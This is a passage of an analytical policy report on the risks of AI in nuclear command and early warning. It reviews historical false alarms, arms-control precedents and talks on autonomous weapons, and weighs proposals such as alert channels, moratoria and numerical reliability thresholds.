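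There is also evidence of too little trust. In a survey that Horowitz cites, soldiers who call in air strikes preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when both had the same capabilities. AI Frontiers cites a poll in which only 3 per cent of Americans thought people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Neither finding shows how someone at a console would behave with only minutes to decide. None of these studies tested how serving missile-warning officers respond to a false alarm from an AI system, though a military could run that experiment fairly cheaply and may already have done so in secret.

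### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the displays show a changing number of attacking missiles. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, the Soviet system reported five American missiles at its highest level of confidence. Its satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as a missile in flight, as Nazir and Imtiaz recount. Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack.

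None of these cases involved machine learning, so they cannot be used to estimate how often AI would fail. But they show that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, and that people caught the errors using knowledge from outside the faulty part. It is unclear whether AI would have helped. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working, so better missile-recognition software would have made no difference, though a program that compared the displays with the raw sensor data might have exposed the fault. In 1983 better image recognition could have identified the sunlight, but only if someone had thought to include that effect in its training.

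Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he knew how the satellites worked and that they could fail. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that an official would find it much harder to disagree with a 94 per cent probability of attack from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. Their claim that Soviet retaliation would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had reported an attack is weaker, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and Soviet radars would not have shown any missiles.

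The historical record is also skewed, because every alarm in it ended without a war. Payne makes the same point in *AI Arms and Influence* about the taboo on nuclear use, which may look stronger than it is because the world has seen only the crises it survived.

### Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

The best recent evidence on mobile missiles comes from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. According to AI Frontiers, all sides used AI to find targets, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. But the war then became a long contest in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering American drones could find them. After each strike, the attackers had to work out whether they had hit the target.

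This shows that AI can speed up the hunt for launchers, but a faster hunt is still far from a disarming first strike, since these attackers were still looking after months. However, Iran's weapons were not nuclear, and a country with ten nuclear launchers has far fewer to hide. No published count shows what share of the Iranian launchers survived, so we can't tell from this war whether a small arsenal would be safe.

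There is even less evidence about submarines. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that aimed to collect data about the sea and train software to track better than people can, but he reports no result. A navy that had learned to follow its rival's submarines would keep it secret, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring.

Defenders can use decoys to make tracking less useful, even without hiding their launchers. Suppose ten launchers drive around among 40 convincing decoys. An attacker who follows all 50 vehicles perfectly but can't tell them apart needs at least 50 warheads instead of ten. If software can rule out 30 of the decoys, the number falls to 20. The outcome depends on whether recognition or imitation improves faster. Defenders have an advantage because they know exactly what their own launchers look like and can change their appearance the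 day before a war, while the attacker's software was trained on older pictures. But a decoy that looks right on camera may not give off the right heat or radio signals, and AI is good at combining such clues.

AI Frontiers reports that recent Chinese war games have rehearsed battles in which each side's AI tries to mislead the other's. Testing Edward Geist's argument that AI favours deception would require a trial of current tracking software against current decoys, and nobody has published one. On present evidence, AI could plausibly expose a small force of land-based missiles, but there is little sign that it could expose submarines in the open ocean.

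### The sceptics' case

AI Frontiers argues that the focus on machines starting nuclear wars is a mistake because no leader would let one do so. Politicians would not hand over the most important decision of their lives, or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Dictators are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a launch. An elected leader who proposed giving that authority to software would probably lose office.

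Militaries also have little need for AI in nuclear decision-making. AI is useful in fast conventional wars, where forces must repeatedly find moving targets, strike them and check the results. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which mentioned nuclear decision-making. American commanders have shown similar reluctance. Horowitz recalls that in 2016 the head of the Air Force's Global Strike Command said he wanted a crew on board the new B-21 bomber, particularly because of its nuclear role.

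This is persuasive about the launch decision, with one exception, a system called Perimeter that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to broadcast the order if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service, and people may have remained the last step before a launch. Still, an authoritarian government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike was willing to automate much of the process. The Chinese procurement study is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the armed forces would be unlikely to advertise their most secret nuclear projects.

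The larger problem for the sceptics is that most governments have a different worry, which is that people will act on bad information from a machine. Britain and Pakistan both warned of this. Even a leader who insists on making the launch decision has to rely on other people's sensors and summaries. AI Frontiers replies that armed forces are not putting AI into nuclear decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with American plans to use it for data processing and decision support in nuclear command.

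AI Frontiers also names arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as three ways in which AI makes nuclear war between humans more likely. These are close to the risks governments describe, so the sceptics support much of the shared assessment. On arms racing, the commentary cites the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. It argues that AI makes such mistakes more likely because algorithms, unlike ships and missiles, can't be counted.

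There is direct evidence on miscalculation. Nazir and Imtiaz report that during the fighting of May 2025, people online shared a fake recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. AI Frontiers adds that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to and shared AI-generated images. No one has shown that any of this material changed a nuclear decision.

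The argument about speed is the weakest of the three. AI Frontiers says that new hypersonic gliders, which use AI to manoeuvre around defences, could cut the time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. But a rocket launches the glider, so American satellites would still give the first warning early. Only the radar confirmation would come late, because the glider flies low. A country without warning satellites would lose more warning time. In either case, the glider's flight path would shorten the warning more than its use of AI would.

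### Which agreed effects have evidence behind them?

| Effect | State of the evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading output | Well supported for language models and for fabricated images and recordings | Error rates for military warning software |
| Automation bias | Well supported in laboratories and in air defence | Tests on nuclear warning crews and national leaders |
| Corrupted data and cyber attack | Plausible: engineers have long struggled to make AI resist manipulated inputs | A known attack on AI in a command system |
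| Faster conventional escalation | Plausible: AI has sped up targeting in real wars | A war in which that speed brought nuclear use closer |
| Shorter decision time | Plausible, though AI could also save time | Measurements of how staffs use the minutes they gain |
| Threats to second-strike forces | Plausible for small land-based forces, unsupported for submarines in the open ocean | Trials against decoys and a hiding opponent |
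| Better warning or verification | Untested in public | Results from any working system |

Better warning, the benefit that nuclear-armed states mention most often, therefore has less public evidence behind it than the two dangers at the top of the table. This may be because the relevant results are secret. Academics can also show more easily that a chatbot contradicts itself than that a classified radar program works.

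There is also no published experiment testing how a false AI assessment would affect a nuclear decision when trained staff can consult other sensors before it reaches the person with authority to launch. Jensen and colleagues call for research in that direction, including studies of people and models working together and of how human experts respond to the same scenarios. The existing evidence supports governments in saying that AI could contribute to an unintended nuclear war, but nobody can yet give a defensible estimate of how likely that is.

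## When has a shared view of a danger led states to arms control?

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a way to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, although nobody could reliably estimate that risk. States can therefore act on a danger before they know how likely it is. Political scientists disagree about why they sometimes do. Some think a shared understanding of the problem shapes what governments want. Others think governments sign agreements when doing so serves their interests and adopt the experts' language afterwards.

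### How experts might come first

The best-known version of the first view is in *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that governments need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a practical project. Governments that merely voice the same worry about AI share something like the causal beliefs, but they may not share the values, standards or project.

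The theory starts with a government facing a problem whose outcome depends on what other states do and whose consequences it can only partly estimate. Haas gives avoiding nuclear destruction as an example. The government asks specialists to explain how the problem works, and their explanation affects how it sees its own interests. If the specialists gain influence inside ministries and international organisations, their view can outlast the crisis that made people listen to them. A government they have persuaded may also persuade others.

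Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied this to nuclear weapons. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of American physicists, economists and strategists, including Thomas Schelling, worked out a theory of arms control. They concluded that missile defences could be dangerous because they could make striking first much more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds 100 interceptors that never miss. If the enemy fires all its missiles first, the interceptors stop only a tenth of them. But if the side with interceptors attacks first and destroys 900 of the enemy's missiles, it can stop the remaining 100.

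According to Adler, the American government chose these ideas as its basis for negotiating, they spread to the Soviet Union, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 put them into practice. The experts were never unanimous, but Adler describes several factions with enough in common to stand together against rivals, including strategists who thought a nuclear war could be won. Most senior American officers found the theories odd.

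### The case that interests decide

Critics doubt that experts have this much influence. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, defends the theory but sets out the main objections. Experts may lack access to decision-makers, or lose the argument to someone more persuasive. They may reflect their own country's strategic interests rather than their science. And once they join a political coalition to get their policies adopted, they are bargaining like other political actors. Haas concedes that how far governments follow experts depends strongly on the international distribution of power.

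The ABM Treaty fits the critics' account fairly well. Both governments wanted to avoid a very expensive arms race, and the Soviet Union had reason to fear American technology. Moscow later built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk and admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty, so it had at best only partly accepted the shared view of the danger. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted missile defences and Russia was too weak to stop it.

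Interests explain less well why the two governments limited defences so tightly, since most people would have thought defences the harmless part of an arsenal. Adler's account offers a reason. It is hard to prove that Soviet leaders accepted the theory rather than merely finding the treaty useful, but without the theory there might have been no treaty.

An earlier failure supports the critics more directly. In November 1958 experts from ten Eastern and Western countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks, which both sides feared. The Western experts wanted to study inspection techniques, while the Soviet side wanted to discuss political measures such as troop reductions. The meeting ended after five weeks without any agreement. Adler quotes the Norwegian analyst Johan Holst, who observed that the Westerners expected to "convince the Easterners by logical argument".

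### The hotline and the accident agreement

Schelling and others had proposed a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The crisis showed why the two governments needed one. A long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took roughly half a day to reach the White House in full. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled handing coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

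The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It carried typed messages rather than voices, to avoid misunderstandings and give leaders time to think. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards a damaged US ship were on a rescue mission. A Soviet commander watching them on radar might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

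The accident agreement came out of the first strategic arms talks. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The second crash was near an early-warning radar, so a nuclear explosion there could have looked like the start of an attack. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to guard their weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, and to notify the other at once if an unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear explosion. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each would also announce in advance any missile tests that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other.

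Both agreements were possible in large part because neither required giving up any weapons. Self-interest clearly played a role. A government that tells its rival about its own accident protects itself, because the rival might otherwise retaliate. Soviet negotiators also proposed joint action against any third country that provoked a nuclear war, but the United States refused because it thought they meant China. Still, the experts had already worked out what a useful agreement would look like, so governments had a design they could adopt when the crisis came.

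### The seismologists and the test ban

Underground nuclear explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other. Earthquakes also tend to produce stronger surface waves than explosions whose waves through the earth's interior are equally strong. With enough stations, seismologists can locate a disturbance and usually tell which kind it was. Scientists from rival countries could work together on the technical question of whether these methods were reliable enough to police a ban on nuclear tests.

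In 1976, following a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide seismic network. The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. American, British and Soviet negotiators began test-ban talks the next year, but the talks stopped in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The seismologists kept meeting, and in 1984 experts in more than thirty countries tried out their system by exchanging measurements such as the arrival times of seismic waves. In a second trial in 1991 they exchanged the recordings themselves, and a third began in 1995.

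When governments opened negotiations on a test ban in January 1994, they already had a tested design for much of the monitoring. India blocked the treaty in Geneva in August 1996, partly because it contained no timetable for nuclear disarmament. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

The talks started only with the end of the Cold War, because seventeen years of good seismology under earlier governments had not been enough. The scientists also could not bring the treaty into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

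The network works anyway, and has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. The network may miss very small or deliberately muffled explosions, so it cannot settle every accusation, including the recent American one against China. But these accusations at least concern explosions, which instruments might record.

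### A nuclear war cannot be won

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that neither side would seek military superiority. The statement about nuclear war did not oblige either government to do anything, and it contained nothing that inspectors could check.

Two agreements followed in 1987. In September the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, permanently staffed offices for exchanging notifications. The 1985 statement had asked experts to study the idea. In December they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched.

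Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending, Reagan sincerely disliked nuclear weapons, and their negotiators were already at work, so the statement alone does not explain the arms control that followed. It probably helped by showing officials on both sides that their leaders were serious, which it could do because the leaders then kept meeting.

When the five nuclear-weapon states repeated the sentence in January 2022, they also reaffirmed that they did not target their nuclear weapons at one another, and said they intended to strengthen national measures against unauthorised or unintended use. On 27 February, three days after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it was putting its deterrent forces on special alert. No joint measure has followed from the 2022 statement. The five states had agreed on the same words as Reagan and Gorbachev, but without negotiations that could lead to joint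 measures.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Russia and the United States both accepted the principles.

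Many governments hoped to turn them into a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026. Peru's ambassador had just proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, leading to a draft treaty by 2028. Support for binding rules was broad but is hard to count. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a tally by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots from the middle of the November review conference, counts all 98 as supporters in its headline, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

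The conference opened on 16 November and never formally adopted its agenda, because Russia objected to the European Union's right to speak, according to Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Delegates worked informally all week. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 a.m., the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the call to negotiate and the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the draft called for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028, and it no longer mentioned prohibitions. States will decide later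 whether the instrument will be binding.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the outcome a setback. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward, given that the need for consensus ruled out a treaty mandate. Each description has some basis, since states will now work on a text but any one of them can block it.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. According to JURIST, Russia also cited its own earlier paper, in which it said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. That statement clearly supports critics of Haas's theory. Both countries had accepted that people must remain responsible, but neither concluded that it should give anything up.

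Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that supporters are increasingly prepared to move outside the convention if it stays blocked. Governments did this with cluster bombs, completing a treaty in 2008 that the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

### What separated the results

| Case | Lasting technical work | Benefit to each side | What the parties can check | Parties | Result |
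|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and accident agreement | Operators on both sides test the line | Avoiding a war by mistake | Whether messages arrive; whether announced launches take place | 2 | Commitments in 1963 and 1971 |
| Test ban | Seismologists met from 1976 to 1996 | Rivals stop testing too | Explosions above a small size | All states could join | Treaty not in force; network works |
| 1985 statement | Arms negotiators and risk-reduction experts | Lower costs and less danger | Nothing in the statement; missiles under the 1987 treaty | 2 | Treaty and notification centres by 1987 |
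| 2022 statement | None tied to it | Reassurance | Nothing | 5 | No joint measure |
| Autonomous weapons | Expert meetings, but no joint trials | Disputed by the leading military powers | Very little, since software is easy to change | 128 | Principles; treaty mandate blocked |

No one can say how much each advantage contributed, because there are so few cases and the advantages tend to occur together. Mutual benefit is the most likely to be indispensable. In 1963 and 1971 each government gained from keeping its promise even if it distrusted the other. A state that expects to lead in autonomous weapons may think it would lose by accepting limits on them.

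The more a state gives up under an agreement, the more checking the agreement seems to need. A government that secretly neglected the hotline would mostly harm itself, so that agreement needed no inspectors. But a government that secretly tested warheads while its rival stopped could gain an advantage, so governments wanted a monitoring network before they banned tests.

A lasting channel is not enough by itself. The talks on autonomous weapons survived the invasion of Ukraine and still produced no treaty. The seismologists had an easier question because they could record the same earthquake, compare results and find out who was wrong. No experiment can settle whether existing law is adequate. This fits research that Cross summarises, which found that experts are more persuasive about natural systems than social ones, and when respected quantitative data exist.

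The number of parties matters less than whether the states with the weapons want an agreement. Having fewer parties helps mainly when decisions require consensus, which gives each party a veto. But the United States and Russia were the chief opponents of a mandate on autonomous weapons, so excluding the other 126 states would not have produced a mandate.

Governments' statements on AI and nuclear weapons are closer to the 1985 sentence and the eleven principles than to the seismologists' work. Governments agree about the danger of an unintended war, which gives them a common interest like the one behind the hotline. Some of the underlying questions are testable, such as how often warning software mistakes harmless signals for missiles, but no joint body has run such a test. The hotline and the accident agreement followed frightening events that both governments knew about, whereas a serious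 AI error inside one country's warning system could stay secret, leaving its rivals unable to learn from it.

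## What could states build on their shared assessment of AI?

The table orders the proposals by how much they would require of a state. They range from writing down an agreed account of the dangers, which would require almost nothing, to letting foreign inspectors into a nuclear command centre, which no government will currently accept. The last column is a judgement based on what governments have signed and how they have voted, because nobody has formally put most of these proposals to them.

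| Proposal | Agreed effects it rests on | States that could plausibly accept it now |
|---|---|---|
| Joint written assessment | Misleading output, automation bias, unintended escalation | France, Britain, Pakistan, most umbrella states and many TPNW parties; China and Russia in a forum they like |
| Published national policies | Misleading output, automation bias | The United States, Britain and France in some detail; China, Russia, India and Pakistan in general terms |
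| Exchanges on tests and failures | Misleading output, corrupted data | The five nuclear-weapon states, for unclassified methods |
| Alert channels | Unintended escalation, cyber attack | The United States and China, which have agreed to one; India and Pakistan |
| Limits on particular uses | Misleading output, shorter decision time | For a ban on machines deciding to launch, the seven that have promised human control; for a moratorium on advanced models, probably none |
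| Verified restrictions | All of these | None for software; perhaps a few for procedures |

### An agreed account of the dangers

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states begin by identifying the attributes of AI systems that they find destabilising. They would then work out how each attribute could cause problems in different command functions and how to reduce the risk. A UN study, run through the First Committee or the Conference on Disarmament, could survey all governments on which risks they prioritise.

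A useful document would have an entry for each function. The entry on missile warning might record that all participants fear false alarms, that some see AI as the best remedy, and that participants disagree about how often AI would fail. Summit texts leave such disagreements out. The document would also need agreed terms, since China and the United States mean different things by NC3. The five nuclear-weapon states already published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015.

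Negotiators could avoid a long argument over the definition of AI by describing what a program does. Russian and Indian officials would understand "software that discards sensor data before a person has seen it" the same way, whether or not they call it AI. Russia has complained that the key terms have no agreed meaning, so it would be awkward for Russia to refuse to help define them, though it would want to do so mainly with other nuclear-armed states.

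A general statement that AI in NC3 is risky would not help much. In a European Leadership Network policy brief, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) argues that the risk depends on the kind of model, where in the system a state puts it, and how much human control and backup it has. The same model could be dangerous in missile warning and helpful in training. Saltini even sees a use for hallucinations in war games, where they would present officers with situations nobody had planned for.

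The brief calls for better risk assessment and for thresholds that AI would have to meet before a state integrated it. It recommends that the European Union lead the international discussion at the REAIM summits, bring AI into the NPT's work and fund research that identifies high-risk uses. The EU could fund the research, but its members' divisions over deterrence would make it harder for the EU to lead the diplomacy.

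Su and colleagues think a new forum dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons is unrealistic. They suggest first testing ideas in smaller settings, such as the working groups of Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, a US-initiated dialogue that includes states with and without nuclear weapons. Successful ideas could then go to the five nuclear-weapon states or a UN body.

### Published policies

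Su and colleagues also want nuclear-armed states to issue national declarations on how they will use AI, perhaps reinforced by a UN Security Council declaration. Resolution 80/23 calls for something similar. The United States already publishes a good deal. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while making it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

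A Chinese or Russian planner would learn very little from those adjectives. A better policy would describe a procedure. For example, it could require an officer to compare every warning with readings from a second sensor that doesn't depend on the same AI software before the warning reaches the president.

Such details sometimes help an attacker, and defence ministries will object to disclosing them for that reason. If a state revealed which sensor it trusts most, an enemy would know which one to jam first. But it is already public that the American system needs two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack, and an attacker cannot learn from this how to fool either kind.

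Much of the regulation would be domestic. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts civilian uses of AI by risk and puts heavier duties on the suppliers of riskier ones. Su and colleagues suggest that governments regulate AI for nuclear systems in the same way, even where the systems are classified. A government could publish the risk levels but keep secret which products fall into each. The United States, in its "fail-safe review" of 2022, searched its nuclear forces for faults that might lead to accidental or unauthorised use. A government could also announce that it had done a similar review and that the review had covered AI.

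Some non-nuclear states have a different objection. Su and colleagues report that officials from these states worried in closed meetings that stressing human control might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because of this concern, the United States dropped the nuclear sentence from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. A national declaration could address the concern by including the Seoul summit's proviso about disarmament, and it needs no other government's signature.

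### Comparing tests and failures

Nuclear-armed states have a selfish reason to want their rivals' warning software to work. If Chinese software mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, the error could kill Americans. A state can therefore gain by helping a rival make its warning software more reliable, which is unusual in military affairs.

Sharing warning software is risky because a program that tells warheads from decoys for a warning officer can do the same for someone choosing targets. States would therefore do better to exchange methods than algorithms. A state could explain how it tests whether officers trust a program too much, or how it looks for corrupted training data. States could also agree on a set of synthetic satellite images, some showing launches and others showing fires or reflections, and each country's engineers would test their own models on them. They might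 keep the scores secret and publish only the kinds of mistakes they found.

Governments may have begun some of this work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Washington and Beijing expect to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to the Reuters report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was describing talks on advanced AI in general, so the tests may not involve missile warning. Asked about AI in NC3, Britain's Ministry of Defence told Parliament in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive applications. Su and colleagues cite this as a sign that governments recognise the need for such work.

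The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva could host an exchange. In summer 2026 it set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security with money from all five nuclear-weapon states, according to the institute's head, Robin Geiss, in the Associated Press report *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026). The centre planned to launch a forum on military AI on 22 October for governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. It is also drafting voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI.

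Geiss warned that the margin for human judgement is narrowing "including in the nuclear domain", but the Associated Press found him vague about what the forum would do. Funding a research centre does not commit a government to its conclusions, and the amounts may be small. Still, Russia and the United States both fund this centre, even though they opposed the General Assembly's resolution on military AI. They seem to object less to the UN studying military AI than to it making rules.

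In such an exchange, governments would describe failures they had already fixed and keep quiet about the rest. Others could still learn from the fixed failures, because they may be about to make the same mistakes. The Arms Control Association goes further in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposing that military officials from the nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI-assisted tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks. For China, which opposes uniform standards of transparency, that would be a much bigger step than comparing test methods.

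### Alert channels

On 20 September 2026, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the Americans had kept export controls on chips out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

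It accepted within the week. On 26 September, after President Xi's state visit, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms this from the Chinese side. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

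The two governments have agreed on the channel but have made few details public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent then announced that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports nothing new about the channel. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

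By Bessent's account, the presidents' agreement covers more kinds of operation than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it also leaves out the warning and advice that come before a decision.

The alert channel was not designed for nuclear command. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). An official who handles trade talks may be unable to reach a missile-warning centre at night. The planned military memorandum might be a better place for nuclear alerts.

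Su and colleagues suggest separate hotlines for AI-related operations, which they think would be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. A state might use one if its uncrewed aircraft strayed towards a rival's radar, or if it found that someone had tampered with its warning software. The two sides would agree in advance which events to report and what a message must contain, so that neither had to draft one in a crisis.

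The obvious weakness is that the sender can lie, since a government planning an attack could call its first move a malfunction. Suppose a drone is flying towards an early-warning radar, and the radar's owner thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that a government whose drone had malfunctioned would send an alert 80 per cent of the time, and that an attacker would send a false one 20 per cent of the time. Then

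P(attack given alert) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The alert lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 50 to 20 per cent, even though it could be a lie. But if no alert comes, the estimate rises to 80 per cent, because attackers usually stay silent. Without a channel for alerts, silence would have left the estimate at 50 per cent.

AI makes it more likely that a government will fail to warn others without meaning to hide anything, because it may not know that its own software has gone wrong. A hotline should therefore let the worried side ask a question and expect an answer within minutes. Alerts are also more useful if they contain details the receiver can check, such as a drone's position and course. Experts interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on crisis management and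 cybersecurity, but saw mistrust as a major obstacle.

### Limits on particular uses

Su and colleagues give a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an example of a concrete goal that states could reach soon. They think no such system is in operation yet. In the United States, members of Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to forbid spending on autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, also calls fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky and opposes using AI for automated retaliation.

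All seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control could accept a ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in that decision is "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility of doing so later. A ban on uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons would be harder to agree. Russia could argue that a person gives the order to its Poseidon drone and the machine only steers. Su and colleagues add that the ban might have to cover all uncrewed vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because states would otherwise call their systems conventional. That could include many drones that armed forces want for conventional wars.

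Sceptics such as AI Frontiers think no government will let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, even without a ban. If so, states would give up little by accepting a ban, and it might restrain a frightened government later. But it would not address misleading AI output or short decision times, which are the problems governments agree on.

Some analysts have proposed a moratorium on advanced models in NC3, which would deal with those effects directly. For a fixed period, states would keep deep-learning models, including large language models, out of functions where an error could reach a leader as a warning or a recommended response. Older rule-based software could stay. Much of the case for a moratorium is in Saltini's brief, which describes these models as unreliable, opaque, open to new kinds of cyber attack and hard to align with human values. According to the brief, no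 technique as of early 2025 could make large models understandable without making them perform somewhat worse.

The moratorium would need to define which uses of AI it covers. Presenters at a 2025 Federation of American Scientists (FAS) workshop were less worried about outputs that people can check without time pressure. Under that test, the moratorium would allow a model that predicts when a pump in a missile silo will fail, but not one that interprets a radar track for a president with six minutes left to decide. Lin (2025) also names predictive maintenance and planning as areas where AI could help.

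No nuclear-armed state looks ready for a moratorium. American officers could argue that it would deprive them of better warning, but that benefit is still unproven in public, and the moratorium could end for any function that passed an agreed test. A model outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) whose output reaches NC3 would be harder to cover. A state would have to label all AI-generated material in its intelligence reports.

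States could agree on thresholds instead of a moratorium. In War on the Rocks, Saltini and Pan argue for a numerical limit on the acceptable probability of an accidental launch, because promises to keep a human in the loop do not by themselves make such a launch unlikely. A limit applies to the whole system, including the people in it, and lets engineers choose how to meet it. But it is very hard to prove that a system meets a strict limit. If a system has made no errors in n independent tests, engineers can be 95 per cent sure that its error rate is below about 3/n. They would need about 300 error-free tests to show a rate below 1 in 100, and about three million to show a rate below 1 in a million.

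Software can run three million simulated tests, but officers cannot complete three million drills. Shanahan also warns that no current simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Backups help a little. If two warning systems have unrelated errors, each could meet a looser limit of 1 in 1,000, which takes only about 3,000 error-free tests per system. But someone then has to show that the errors are unrelated. A numerical limit would therefore be more useful for ruling out bad systems than for certifying good ones.

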